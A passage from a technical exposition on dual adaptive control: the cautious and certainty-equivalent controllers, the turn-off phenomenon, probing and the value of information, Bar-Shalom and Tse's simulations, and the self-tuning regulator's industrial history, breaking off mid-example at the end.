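Such a covariance arises when a controller has long used the feedback u = −k x. All its data then come from x(t+1) = (a − k b) x + w. These data determine a − k b well but neither coefficient separately, so an overestimate of b goes with an overestimate of a. In the limit where a − k b is known exactly, the uncertainty adds v (u + k x)² to the expected cost. The penalty now falls on departures from the old feedback, which is the only action whose result is predictable. A very uncertain cautious controller therefore keeps using the old feedback, and its new data still give information only about a − k b.

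Brainard's policymaker acts only once. According to Wang and colleagues, Edward Prescott studied the repeated problem in economics in 1972 and stressed the conflict between performing well now and experimenting.

### Turn-off

A regulator has to act again at the next step with whatever it has learned. Bayes' rule for the variance is easier to read in terms of precision, the reciprocal of the variance:

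1/v′ = 1/v + u²/q

Each control adds u²/q to the precision. When the variance v is large, the cautious control is roughly −a m x/v, so it shrinks as 1/v and the information it provides shrinks as 1/v², which leads to turn-off. Klenske and Hennig cite Masanao Aoki (1967) and Bar-Shalom (1981) for this phenomenon, and Wittenmark's 1971 report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, is about it.

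The cautious controller could learn much more about the gain for a small increase in expected cost. For any v, a control of size √(q/v) halves the variance, and its penalty v u² is exactly q, the same as the contribution of one step's noise. In the example with v = 1000, this control is −0.01, ten times the cautious one. It raises the expected cost of the step from 0.999 to 1.08 and cuts the variance to 500. The stronger control is better here even if only one more step follows. With the best control for the updated belief in that step, the expected total cost (noise included) is 2.00 after the stronger control and 2.29 after the cautious one.

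Klenske and Hennig write that the cautious system "will never learn or act", even when the state is far from its target. This is true in the limit of infinite variance, but at any finite variance the controller still learns a little. For large v, each step reduces the variance by about (a m x)²/q, which does not depend on v. In the example this is 10 per step, so the variance drops from 1000 to 990.

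The estimate m moves as well. For large v, substituting the cautious control into the update for the mean gives approximately

m′ = m (1 − (a x/√q) ε)

where ε is the standard Gaussian variable that drives the belief. Each step multiplies the estimate by a random factor, and the next control changes in the same proportion. How that factor behaves depends on the size of the state relative to the noise. When a = 1 and x is √10 times the standard deviation of the noise, as in the example, the geometric mean of the factor's size is about 1.76, so the estimate tends to grow and the controller usually wakes up within several steps. When x is only as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the geometric mean is about 0.81. The estimate then tends to lose a fifth of its size per step, and the controller becomes quieter still.

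Turn-off is therefore most persistent when the state is already close to its target. If the system is stable without control (|a| well below 1), the state can stay there indefinitely and the controller may never recover. If a = 1, the system is an integrator and deviations do not decay by themselves, so noise accumulates while the controller is idle until the state is large enough for learning to resume.

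### Quiet periods and bursts

If the gain drifts, the problem recurs. Suppose b changes at random, adding 0.2 to v at every step. With q = 0.1 and a = m = 1, a cautious controller reduces v by only about 0.1 per step when v is large and x = 0.1. The drift adds more than that, so the uncertainty rises and the control shrinks further. Meanwhile, the noise carries the state away from zero. By the time x reaches 1, the controller reduces v by about 10 per step, far more than the drift adds.

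The control then grows quickly while the gain estimate is still poor, so it may be much too strong or have the wrong sign, and the state jumps. The jump is large compared with the noise, so the estimate becomes accurate and the controller brings the state back to its target. Because the state is now small, the controls are small too and carry little information. The drift begins to add more uncertainty than the controls remove, and another quiet period starts.

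DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023), a set of course slides, likewise describes turn-off as happening "in periods", usually when the gain or the control signal is small. It recommends the cautious controller for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, and advises against it for time-varying systems. The certainty-equivalent controller does not turn off, since v does not appear in its formula, but it also cannot detect when its estimate is too old to trust.

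### A best first move for two steps

The third controller takes into account what it will learn. The calculation is still manageable with two steps. No step follows the second, so the cautious rule is optimal there, using the m′ and v′ that result from the first step, and only the first control remains to be chosen. For the example with v = 10, numerical integration over the outcomes of the first step gives these totals, including noise.

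| First control | Expected cost of first step | Expected cost of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| −0.083 (cautious) | 1.02 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| −0.15 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.77 |
| −0.5 (certainty-equivalent) | 3.10 | 0.61 | 3.71 |

The best first control is close to −0.15, almost twice the cautious control and less than a third of the certainty-equivalent one. Compared with the cautious control, it raises the first-step cost by 0.05 and lowers the second-step cost by 0.17. The certainty-equivalent control gives the lowest second-step cost, but its first-step cost is far too high for the information it provides.

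The gain here has a positive mean, so the controller probes by pushing somewhat harder in the direction it would push anyway. In Feldbaum's setting, where the sign of the gain was unknown, both directions were equally good.

### The computed long-run controller

*Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) computes the optimal controller over many steps. The system has a = 1 and a constant unknown gain b, and control is not penalized. No fixed feedback rule can control such an integrator if the sign of b is unknown, because a rule that corrects deviations for one sign amplifies them for the other.

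Changing units made the computation feasible by reducing the three numbers in the belief state to two ratios. One is x/√q, the deviation measured in standard deviations of the noise. The other is β = m/√v, the estimated gain measured in standard deviations of its error. A grid over two numbers is small, but solving the Bellman equation numerically still caused problems, which the paper reviews.

To compare controllers, they used the fraction of the deviation that each one expects to remove, −m u/x. For the certainty-equivalent controller this is always 1. For the cautious controller it is β²/(1 + β²), which is one half when the estimate is as large as its standard error. The optimal controller has no formula, but Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, gives an approximation for long horizons. In the notation used here, for positive x and m, it is

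u ≈ −(x/m) (0.56β + β²)/(2.2 + 0.08β + β²) − [1.9/(1.7 + β⁴)] √(q/v)

The first part is close to the cautious control. At β = 1 it removes 48% of the deviation, while the cautious control removes 50%, and at β = 2 both remove about 80%. The second part is a probe whose size does not depend on the state. When the gain is very uncertain, the probe is about 1.1 √(q/v), slightly more than the control that halves the variance. When the estimate is good, β⁴ is large and the probe disappears.

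The next table applies the three rules with m, v and q all equal to 1.

| State x | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Long-run optimal (approximation) | Variance left by caution | Variance left by the optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.75 | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.18 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −5 | −2.5 | −3.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 20 | −20 | −10 | −10.2 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

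Far from the target, the optimal controller is cautious. A large deviation calls for a large control anyway, and that control provides enough information without extra probing. Close to the target, the optimal controller acts more strongly than either of the others. At x = 0.1 there is almost nothing to correct, so the cautious controller does almost nothing. The optimal controller deliberately pushes the state past zero to get information while performance is good, which raises the expected squared state at the next step from about 1.0 to 2.0. In this example, it acts more strongly than the certainty-equivalence controller below about x = 1.3 and less strongly above it. With m = 3, where the estimate is already fairly accurate, the three rules nearly coincide.

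Åström also shows a simulation of 4,000 steps in which the gain varies tenfold in size and changes sign halfway through. The dual controller controls the system with little difficulty. It starts probing well before the sign changes, because the gain is already small and therefore hard to estimate. As the gain passes through zero, the controller jumps between caution and probing.

*Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) reports that a good approximation to the dual controller performs much better than both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controller when the gain varies with time. Cervin alternated between estimating the current controller's cost-to-go and improving the controller, and stored the estimates in a network of bell-shaped functions instead of a grid. The result fits the account of bursts above, since a varying gain repeatedly makes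 the old gain estimate useless. It does not show how much probing is worth when the gain is constant and a controller needs to learn it only once.

The approximation, caution plus a probe, also suggests how to build controllers for larger systems, where nobody can compute the optimum. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that many practical dual controllers start from the cautious one and add probing, for instance through an extra term in the loss that measures the quality of the estimates. That term must depend on the control being chosen, because a penalty on the present variance alone would add the same amount to the loss for every option and leave the choice unchanged.

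### When not learning is optimal

A controller that doesn't experiment can be optimal, although engineers generally treat turn-off as a defect. At the last step of any plan, new information can no longer be used, so the cautious control is optimal. Economists have also found longer problems in which the best policy produces no learning. Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady, for example, studied a case where one action gives the same results under every hypothesis, so a decision-maker who settles on it never finds out which hypothesis is true.

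*Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (Jia, 2026) gives an exact boundary for an unknown gain. In the basic version, a controller acts continuously for a time T and observes a signal that moves at the rate h a, where a is now the action and h the unknown gain, with noise of variance 1 per unit of time. The loss per unit of time is ½(a + h)², so the ideal action is −h, but h is known only to lie between −H and H. A controller that always chooses zero learns nothing and loses at most T H²/2.

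Jia proves that no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss if and only if

H⁴ T ≤ ½

For T = 1 the threshold is H ≈ 0.84. For T = 10,000 it falls to about 0.084, because experimenting can be worthwhile for a smaller unknown gain when the controller will use the result for longer. With d unknown gains and a single signal, the right-hand side becomes d²/2, and H bounds the length of the gain vector. Learning several gains through one signal is harder, so the region where the controller should not try to learn them is larger.

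A rough calculation for T = 1 explains the threshold. Suppose h is either H or −H with equal probability. A brief probe in a random direction with total squared size e adds e/2 to the loss and, if e is small, gives an estimate of h whose mean square is about H⁴ e. Acting on that estimate for the rest of the time reduces the loss by H⁴ e/2. If the controller learned nothing more, the probe would lower the total loss only when H⁴ exceeded 1. But later actions also generate information that improves the actions after them. Including this effect in the small-signal dynamic programme lowers the break-even point to H⁴ = ½, in agreement with the theorem.

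Just above the threshold, experimenting improves on zero control, but a designer who leaves out the probe loses very little. Jia shows that the improvement grows roughly as the fourth power of δ = √2 H² − 1, the distance above the threshold, so doubling δ multiplies the improvement by about sixteen.

The theorem extends to repeated control tasks in which the state starts at zero, control has a quadratic cost, and the remaining cost is a smooth convex function of the final state. Over many episodes, the task affects the boundary only through the variance of its final cost when the system runs without control. In a single episode, a better strategy may be to wait without learning anything and start a small experiment only if noise carries the state to a region where the final cost is unusually steep.

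Jia's result does not apply directly to the regulator above, because its conditions exclude quadratic final costs and it uses a worst-case criterion, while the cautious controller averages over a belief. The effect of uncertainty is also reversed. In Jia's problem, zero control is right when the unknown gain is certain to be small, and a wider range of possible gains makes experiments worthwhile, but the cautious controller applies less control as that range widens. With v = 1000, the gain could easily be 30 or −30, and knowing which would let the controller remove nearly the whole deviation with a tiny control.

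## Simulations that separate the price of caution from the value of probing

Åström and Helmersson could compute the long-run optimum on a grid for one unknown gain because its belief state reduces to two numbers. A grid is infeasible with several unknown coefficients, so a controller that is to probe sensibly needs an estimate of the value of information that takes less computation. Edison Tse, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Lewis Meier published such an approximation in 1973. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), Bar-Shalom and Tse derived it more rigorously and split its cost function into parts, so that an engineer can see how much caution and probing each change the control.

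### A cost in three parts

The controller evaluates one candidate control u at a time. It predicts the next state from u and its current estimates, then plans the remaining steps as a certainty-equivalent controller would, ignoring the noise. This gives the nominal trajectory, a single path of states and controls up to the last step.

The real trajectory will deviate from the nominal one because of noise and estimation errors. The controller therefore expands the remaining cost around the nominal trajectory and keeps terms up to second order in the deviations. Dynamic programming solves this quadratic problem in one backward pass. The solution includes corrections to the later controls, which depend on the estimates the controller will have by then.

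To predict how accurate those estimates will be, the controller runs the update rule for the variances along the nominal trajectory. It can do this before taking any measurements because, in this approximation, the variances depend on the controls but not on the measured values. It then adds up the cost and repeats the calculation with other values of u until it finds the one with the lowest cost. It applies that control, measures the result, and starts again. A complete run of 20 steps, with three states and six unknown coefficients, took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, a mainframe of the time.

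The deterministic part of the cost is the cost of the nominal trajectory. The caution part comes from uncertainty that the present control cannot reduce, such as the current variance of the gain, but the control still affects how much this uncertainty adds to the cost. The probing part comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions, weighted by how much those decisions depend on it.

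For the scalar system with two steps, all three parts have explicit formulas. Let X = a x + m u be the predicted next state. Let D be the deviation that the second control will face, which is a X plus any constant push on the system. Then

deterministic = X² + r u² + r D² / (r + m²)

caution = [1 + a² r / (r + m²)] (q + u² v) − 4 a r m D u v / (r + m²)² + r (3m² − r) D² v / (r + m²)³ + q

probing = (r − m²)² D² v′ / (r + m²)³

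Only the probing part contains v′, the variance after learning. This part is zero when D is zero, because a better estimate of the gain doesn't help when there is nothing left to correct. The caution part begins with the familiar v u², enlarged because an error in the next state carries over into the one after. Its middle term accounts for the case where the gain is weaker than estimated, so that the first control leaves a larger deviation and the second is also less able to remove it.

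### Seven two-period problems

Bar-Shalom and Tse compared six controllers on a scalar system that starts at zero while a known constant pushes it away. The gain has variance 0.5 in every case. For each first control, they drew 10,000 gains from the prior, simulated the first period, updated the belief, applied the best second control and averaged the cost. They then searched for the first control with the lowest average cost. They used the same random draws for every control, so the differences between the averages are more reliable than the averages themselves.

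The cautious controller in this comparison plans both periods as if the variance of the gain would stay at its current value. The table lists each first control followed by its average cost.

| Case | Setting | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Three-part cost | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a = 0.7, push 3.5, m = −0.5, q = 0.2, r = 1 | 2.53 / 18.16 | 1.71 / 17.24 | 1.33 / 17.35 | 1.63 / 17.23 |
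| II | as I, but r = 0.2 | 5.30 / 17.18 | 2.69 / 12.53 | 2.00 / 12.65 | 2.46 / 12.50 |
| III | as II, but q = 1 | 5.30 / 18.47 | 2.69 / 14.55 | 2.04 / 15.07 | 2.85 / 14.54 |
| IV | as II, but m = 0 | 0 / 24.10 | 0 / 24.10 | 2.40 / 18.70 | 1.67 / 17.60 |
| V | as II, but push 1, q = 0.5 | 1.51 / 2.114 | 0.77 / 1.889 | 0.58 / 1.933 | 0.89 / 1.881 |
| VI | as V, but a = 0.25 | 1.25 / 1.563 | 0.62 / 1.414 | 0.55 / 1.422 | 0.70 / 1.411 |
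| VII | as VI, but q = 0.2 and no cost on the first state | 0.34 / 0.656 | 0.49 / 0.633 | 0.08 / 0.681 | 0.85 / 0.605 |

In Case I, caution outweighs probing. In the table's units, lowering the control from 2.53 to 1.33 raises the deterministic part by 0.98 and the probing part by 0.29, but lowers the caution part by 2.99. The approximation therefore predicts a net decrease of 1.72, about twice the 0.81 decrease in the simulation. It also lowers the control too far, since the optimum is 1.63.

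Case IV is another form of the unknown-sign problem. Because the estimated gain is zero, the certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers apply no control and incur a loss of 24.10. Two methods by the economists Elizabeth Chase MacRae and Gregory Chow do the same, even though both were meant to allow for learning. The three-part method applies a control of 2.40 and incurs a loss of 18.70, which closes most of the gap to the optimum of 17.60.

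No suboptimal method had the lowest cost in every case. The cautious controller did best in Cases I and VII, MacRae's method in II, V and VI, Chow's in III and the three-part method in IV, though most of the margins are tiny. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed the cautious controller's good results to the short horizon and to accidental learning. In Case I, for example, its control of 1.71 cuts the variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.06, although it was not chosen for that purpose. A designer who worries about the worst case might prefer the three-part method, because its cost is never more than 13% above the optimum, while the cost of each of the other four methods is about 37% above it in at least one case.

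### Is caution really dominant?

Bar-Shalom and Tse report an optimal first control of 0.85 in Case VII, two and a half times the certainty-equivalent control of 0.34. This contradicts their conclusion that caution dominates probing in every case except IV.

Only part of that difference comes from probing. The cautious controller, whose control is calculated as if nothing will be learned, also exceeds certainty equivalence, with a control of 0.49. Uncertainty about the gain will require a weaker second control, so a stronger first control is needed to compensate. The rest of the increase, from 0.49 to 0.85, comes from taking future learning into account.

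Case VII puts no penalty on the first state. A certainty-equivalent controller therefore has little reason to act in that period, and its control drops from 1.25 in Case VI to 0.34. The optimal control rises from 0.70 to 0.85 because probing now adds little to the total penalty.

The three-part method misses this opportunity. It applies a control of 0.08 and has the highest cost of the six controllers. The weight of its probing part contains the factor (r − m²)², which almost vanishes in Case VII because r is 0.2 and m² is 0.25. The certainty-equivalent control is proportional to m/(r + m²), which peaks at m² = r. Near the peak, a small correction to the estimate hardly changes the control, so the expansion assigns it almost no value. But the uncertainty is large. The gain has a standard deviation of 0.71 and an estimate of −0.5, so the controller may have the wrong sign. Cases II, III, V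 and VI have the same r and m², and in all of them the method's control is below the optimum.

In Case IV the method makes the opposite error and probes too hard, with 2.40 instead of 1.67, because its formula overstates the value of knowing the gain. With m = 0, the weight of the probing part is D²/r. In the units of the table, the formula puts the value of complete knowledge at about 44, but the second-period deviation that this knowledge could help remove adds less than 18 to the loss.

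Other simulations from the same year show how much such an error can add to the average cost. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, tested a simplified version that leaves out the covariance between the state and the unknown coefficients. (In Case I, this omission alone raises the first control from 1.33 to about 1.75.) His task lasted ten periods and had a target only in the last. When the target was zero, the cautious controller had an average cost of 9.7 and the dual controller 10.5. When the target was 100, the average costs were 3,512 and 163, because the dual controller had learned the gain in the earlier periods, when mistakes added little to the cost.

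That system had almost no memory, so a probe disturbed only one period. In a second experiment, deviations persisted and the gain was 1. Over three sets of runs, the cautious controller's average cost was 15.9, against 20.5 for the dual controller, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Norman traced the dual controller's losses to runs in which the initial estimate of the gain happened to be close to zero. In one run, the estimate was 0.157. The dual controller applied an input of −8.1, which at the estimated gain would have moved the state only modestly, but the state went to −8.4. The dual controller's cost for that run was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious controller.

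### Which problems reward probing

Around 1970 the control theorist Murray Wonham argued that allowing for uncertainty brings only marginal improvements unless the disturbances are very large, in which case the system is useless anyway. Bar-Shalom's 1981 answer, reprinted in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985), used the three-part cost to look for exceptions. If the deterministic part is by far the largest, certainty equivalence is good enough. If caution dominates, the model is poor and will stay poor throughout the task. A sophisticated controller can be expected to be worthwhile only where probing dominates.

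Bar-Shalom's example of a probing-dominated problem is intercepting a target. The system has three states and six poorly known coefficients, the task lasts 20 steps, control effort is penalized only lightly, and only the final position counts. Probing made up about 80% of the estimated cost. In simulation, the dual controller improved on certainty equivalence by about 85%, though over only 20 runs, which he called a modest number.

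Two models of the United States economy, both based on the same data, gave different results. Caution dominated in a simple model with five unknown coefficients, while a more elaborate model with three unknown coefficients was essentially deterministic. The classification therefore depends as much on how a system is modeled and estimated as on the system itself. It also depends on the expansion. Classifying Case VII by its three parts would have hidden the benefit of experimenting, because the weight on probing was small.

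The probing part can also give the total cost two minima, as in the problem of the unknown sign, and the search for the best control may then settle on the wrong one. In a scalar example, Bar-Shalom found two minima when the cost put a large weight on the final state, but only one, close to the certainty-equivalent control, when the weight was smaller.

### Waiting for a cheap moment

Klenske and Hennig revived the method in a 2015 preprint, recast it as approximate Bayesian reinforcement learning, and extended it to nonlinear models. Their version neglects second-order effects of the dynamics, so its weights differ from those above. They compared it with certainty equivalence, certainty equivalence plus an exploration bonus (an extra reward for reducing uncertainty), and a controller that knew the true parameters. They ran each controller 50 times in each experiment, using the same random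 seeds for all controllers.

Three of the four experiments used a cart on a rail with an uneven slope. In the timing experiment, the cart had to stay in place for the first few steps. It then had a free period, when its position was not penalized, before it had to move to one side and then the other with high precision. The dual controller held still at first and explored vigorously during the free period. The bonus controller explored from the start because its bonus did not account for the coming free period. The certainty-equivalent controller learned only by accident and began the demanding part with a poor model.

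In the relevance experiment, the slope had two unknown features, one on each side of the starting point, and the required path crossed only one. The bonus controller sometimes explored the wrong side, while the dual controller ignored the feature off its path. This follows from the expansion, because an unknown coefficient that does not affect the nominal trajectory has no weight in the cost.

The model in the last experiment treated the parameters as drifting, so old knowledge decayed. The bonus controller kept leaving its target to refresh its knowledge of a feature it had already passed, while the dual controller let that knowledge decay.

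The table gives average costs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Experiment | True parameters known | Certainty-equivalent | With exploration bonus | Approximate dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar system | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.84 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.43) |
| Timing | 1.75 (0.33) | 2.49 (0.74) | 2.64 (0.37) | 1.96 (0.34) |
| Relevance | 7.15 (3.85) | 15.72 (5.20) | 20.88 (6.74) | 14.33 (5.40) |
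| Drifting parameters | 0.66 (0.51) | 1.76 (0.90) | 84.91 (6.77) | 1.62 (0.56) |

The dual controller has the lowest cost of the three learning controllers in every experiment, but its advantage over certainty equivalence is convincing only in the timing experiment. There it closes about 70% of the gap between certainty equivalence and the controller that knew the parameters, and the difference is more than four times its standard error. In the other three experiments, the difference is at most 1.3 standard errors, calculated as if the two sets of runs were independent, although the controllers shared seeds. Subtracting the costs run by run, as Wenk and Bar-Shalom did in 1980, could give a more precise comparison, but this cannot be done from the published averages.

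The true parameters were also the same in all 50 runs, whereas Bar-Shalom and Tse drew a new gain from the prior for each run. The results therefore show only how the controllers handle one particular cart and do not measure average performance over the prior, which a dual controller is designed to optimise.

The bonus controller's cost of 84.91 depends partly on tuning. With a smaller bonus it would have strayed less, and with no bonus it would have been the certainty-equivalent controller, whose cost was 1.76. A designer who knew about the free period could also have switched the bonus on only then, but that would mean working out by hand what the dual controller calculates from the cost function.

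### Other prices for information

In the scalar system, the bonus that Klenske and Hennig used amounts to adding τ v′ to the cost, where τ is a constant that the designer chooses. The probing part has the same form, but its weight follows from the task and changes with the state, the estimate and the time left. A constant τ gives information the same weight at the last step, when it has no value, as at the first.

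Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, has no such weight, because the learner simply acts on one model drawn at random from its belief. In the scalar system, if the draw gives a gain g, the control for one step is

u = −a g x / (r + g²)

Thompson sampling explores because its draws vary, and it explores less as the belief narrows. It partly accounts for relevance, since uncertainty about a coefficient that does not affect the best action does not affect the choice. But its exploration is poorly timed, because it experiments mainly when the state is far from its target, whereas Åström and Helmersson's optimal controller adds most of its probing close to the target. Thompson sampling's control is proportional to x and never larger than |a x|/(2√r), so with a = r = 1 and x = 0.1 it cannot exceed 0.05.

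In the noiseless problem of the unknown sign, the state starts at 1 and the gain is +1 or −1. Thompson sampling picks a sign at random and applies a full correction. Half the time this brings the state to 0, and half the time it sends it to 2, at a cost of 4, after which the controller knows the sign. The expected total cost is 2. A tiny probe followed by a correction costs little more than 1, and an exploration bonus of any size would lead to such a probe. Over two periods Thompson sampling does no better than a controller that never acts. Over ten periods its expected cost is still 2, while the idle controller's is 10. The extra cost of Thompson sampling's first experiment matters less when the learner can repeat the task many times.

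Value-of-information methods calculate how much an observation is likely to improve a later decision, as the two-step calculation in the previous section does. They give irrelevant observations no value, because those observations could not change any decision. Simple versions count only the next decision, so they undervalue experiments whose benefits come later or only in combination with other experiments.

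Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, picks the action with the lowest ratio

(expected regret)² / (information gained about which action is best)

An action that yields no information has an infinite ratio as long as its regret is positive, so the learner cannot turn off. The denominator counts only information about the best action. However, the basic ratio does not include the time remaining. In a period when no action incurs regret, every informative action has a ratio of zero, so the rule does not distinguish a good experiment from a poor one.

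| Method | What it values | Relevance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing part of the dual cost | less uncertainty in later decisions, at a calculated price | yes, near the nominal trajectory | yes, up to the planning horizon |
| Exploration bonus | less uncertainty of any kind, at a fixed price | no | no |
| Thompson sampling | nothing beyond performance in the model drawn | partly | no |
| Value of information | better later decisions | yes | as far as it looks ahead |
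| Information-directed sampling | knowledge of the best action, relative to regret | yes | no |

Wang and colleagues' analysis from 2026 implies an exact price that covers both. If a control reduces the variance by a small amount, the expected cost-to-go falls by that amount times

∂J/∂v − ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This price changes at each time step because J does, and it is zero when better knowledge would not reduce later costs. To use this price, a controller needs J, which it usually cannot compute.

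Recent engineering work has settled for planning over a short horizon and counting only the uncertainty that affects the decision. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers an electric car looking for its most efficient cruising speed, which changes with wind, load and road. The controller minimises the expected squared distance between its next speed and the unknown best speed. This equals the squared distance between the next speed and the estimated best speed, plus the variance of that estimate. Performance and learning are therefore measured in the same unit, and the designer doesn't have to tune a weight for an exploration bonus. Uncertainty about the car's overall level of consumption is not counted, because it does not affect which speed is best.

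The controller uses several estimates of the unknown parameters to represent its uncertainty. For each candidate control, it predicts how the next measurement would bring the estimates closer together and adds the remaining spread to the objective it minimizes. It looks only one step ahead, so it would not postpone an experiment until a time when it would be less disruptive. The short horizon keeps computation fast, and no decision took longer than 83 microseconds on a vehicle's embedded processor.

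In simulation the controller's cumulative regret was 0.47, compared with 2.99 for an earlier controller that follows the gradient of the same objective. Dong and colleagues also compared it with extremum seeking, a method descended from Feldbaum's automatic optimisers, which continually varies the speed to find out whether faster or slower is better. Both of these methods also explore, so the comparison shows the benefit of solving the problem more accurately. Measuring how much the car gained from probing would require a run without the variance term.

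## Acting on the best estimate and adding noise, from paper mills to regret bounds

Most adaptive controllers that reached industry did not account for the value of information. They fitted a model to recent data, acted as if the model were exact, and relied on disturbances to keep the data informative. Their designers knew about Feldbaum's dual control problem. Åström, who had computed a dual controller with Helmersson, in 2020 called dual control "conceptually very interesting" and "unfortunately very complicated".

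The alternative came from a paper mill, where IBM and the Swedish company Billerud put a paper machine under computer control between 1963 and 1966 to keep the weight and moisture of the paper steady. Even a 1% improvement was very valuable. The engineers ran experiments on the machine, fitted a model to the results and calculated the controller that would give the lowest variance. The project took about 40 person-years.

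### The self-tuning regulator

In 1973 Åström and Wittenmark published a regulator that automated both fitting the model and calculating the control, in about 35 lines of code. At each sampling instant it compares the new measurement with its prediction and corrects its parameter estimates by least squares. It then applies the control that would be best if those estimates were exact. Rudolf Kalman had proposed a similar loop in 1958 and built a special-purpose computer for it, but according to Åström it never worked.

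The self-tuning regulator does not need a correct model. Suppose the noise has some memory, so that the system is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t) + d w(t−1)

and control carries no penalty. The regulator ignores d. It also fixes the gain at a guess b₀ and estimates only a. Its control is u = −(â/b₀) x, so it always predicts a next state of zero, and its prediction error is the next state itself. Least squares adjusts â until that error is uncorrelated with the present state. In this system, successive states are uncorrelated only under the feedback

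u = −[(a + d)/b] x

which is also the feedback with the lowest possible variance. With a = 0.9, b = 1, d = 0.5 and a guess of b₀ = 1.5, the estimate of a settles at 2.1, which is far too high, but the ratio 2.1/1.5 is exactly the 1.4 that the feedback needs. A regulator that used the true a and b and ignored the memory in the noise would have a variance 25% higher. Researchers in Lund and Prague discovered this behaviour in simulations in 1970, before anyone could explain it.

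This result removes much of the reason for probing. A dual controller gives up some immediate control performance to reduce its uncertainty about a and b, whereas this regulator only has to find one ratio, and the closed loop's behavior shows directly whether that ratio is right.

The trials went well. After a test at Billerud in 1973, the Lund group used a self-tuning regulator to control an ore crusher in Kiruna from a computer 1,400 km away. The two were connected through a home-made modem, and the regulator received one measurement every 20 seconds. Åström reports that the crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kW and its production by 15%. On ships in service, a self-tuning autopilot used 3% less fuel than a conventional one. None of these comparisons included a dual controller, so they don't show how much probing would have helped.

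The Swedish company ASEA turned the regulator into a product in the early 1980s, but ordinary sales and commissioning staff found it hard to handle. A simpler device, the relay auto-tuner, sold in much larger numbers. When an operator presses a button, the tuner makes the process oscillate briefly, calculates the controller settings from the oscillation and then stops experimenting. The operator chooses when to run the test, so the device does not have to calculate when a disturbance would do least harm.

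### A machine whose gain changes sign

Graham Goodwin, Peter Ramadge and Peter Caines proved in 1980 that a self-tuning regulator of this kind keeps the system stable and converges to the minimum-variance controller. Their proof assumes the designer knows the time delay, an upper bound on the model's complexity, and the sign of the gain. It also excludes systems in which the best control would have to grow without limit.

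A wood-chip refiner violates the assumption about the sign. It grinds chips into pulp between two plates, and a controller adjusts the gap between the plates to hold the motor load at a target. Normally a smaller gap raises the load. But if the gap gets too small, the pulp pad collapses, and closing the gap further lowers the load. A regulator tuned for normal operation responds to the falling load by closing the gap. According to Allison's thesis, *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load*, a fixed linear controller may therefore speed up the collapse until the plates clash. The usual protection was a vibration monitor that opened the plates wide or shut the refiner down, and a shutdown is expensive.

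In 1982, Guy Dumont published a self-tuning controller for the refiner that moved the plates apart when the estimated gain changed sign. The weakness of such controllers is that they learn the sign only from movements they make for other reasons. The plates hardly move while the load is on target, and the sign can change during that time.

In *Wood Chip Refiner Control* (1988), Dumont and Åström compared passive adaptive control with fault detection, a suboptimal dual controller and dual control proper. They found that the choice of cost function was crucial. The curve of load against gap has a peak, so the same load occurs at two gaps, one of them on the collapsed side. A quadratic penalty on the load error cannot distinguish them. They proposed two nonquadratic costs and calculated the control that minimises each over a single step. These costs gave better results in simulation.

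In *Dual Adaptive Control of Chip Refiner Motor Load*, Allison and colleagues (1995) aimed to regulate the load while avoiding collapse. Their companion paper, *Dual Adaptive Control of Chip Refiner Motor Load: Industrial Results* (1995), describes the method's use at a mill. The controller there had to follow a slow drift in the gain as the plates wore down, and sudden changes in its sign after disturbances in the feed rate or pulp consistency. Ismail later applied a different estimator to the refiner in *On dual control and adaptive Kalman filtering*.

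The refiner has the features that favoured probing in the earlier simulations. The sign of its gain is unknown and can change at any time, and a controller that gets it wrong can wreck the machine. In most industrial loops the sign of the gain is known, and normal disturbances supply enough data without probing.

### How feedback hides what it needs

Control engineers formalize "enough data" as persistent excitation. Let c(k) be the long-run average of u(t) u(t−k). The input u is persistently exciting of order n if the n × n matrix with entries c(i−j) is positive definite. This means no fixed weighted sum of n successive inputs is always zero. A constant input has order 1, because each value minus the previous one is zero. A sine wave has order 2, because two successive values determine the next. White noise, in which each value is independent of the others, has every order. A model with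 more unknown coefficients needs an input of higher order.

Feedback can destroy this variety. Data gathered under a constant feedback law u = −k x determine only a − k b, as with the cautious controller that keeps its old feedback. Adding any number α to b and k α to a leaves this combination unchanged, so the models that fit the data lie on a line. Every pair of measurements also satisfies x = −u/k, so an engineer who fits a curve to input and output may recover the inverse of the controller's law and mistake it for the process. In a simulation with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, Åström found that the estimates did not converge under such feedback.

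One remedy is to add independent noise with variance s to the control. After n steps, the variance of the estimate of b is roughly q/(n s), and that of a − k b is roughly q/(n m), where m is the average squared state. The combination a − k b, which can be learned from the feedback alone, is easy to estimate, but separating a from b gets harder as s shrinks.

### A learner that settles on the wrong model

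In 1979, Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya showed how serious this can be in a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between a finite number of states. Their learner had a finite list of candidate models. At each step it picked the model with the highest likelihood and applied the control that was best for that model. They proved that the learner eventually settles on one model. However, that model is only guaranteed to predict correctly under the control the learner is then using, and in their example the learner could settle on a wrong model.

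The same trap exists in the scalar regulator. Suppose r = 1 and the learner knows that its system is one of two:

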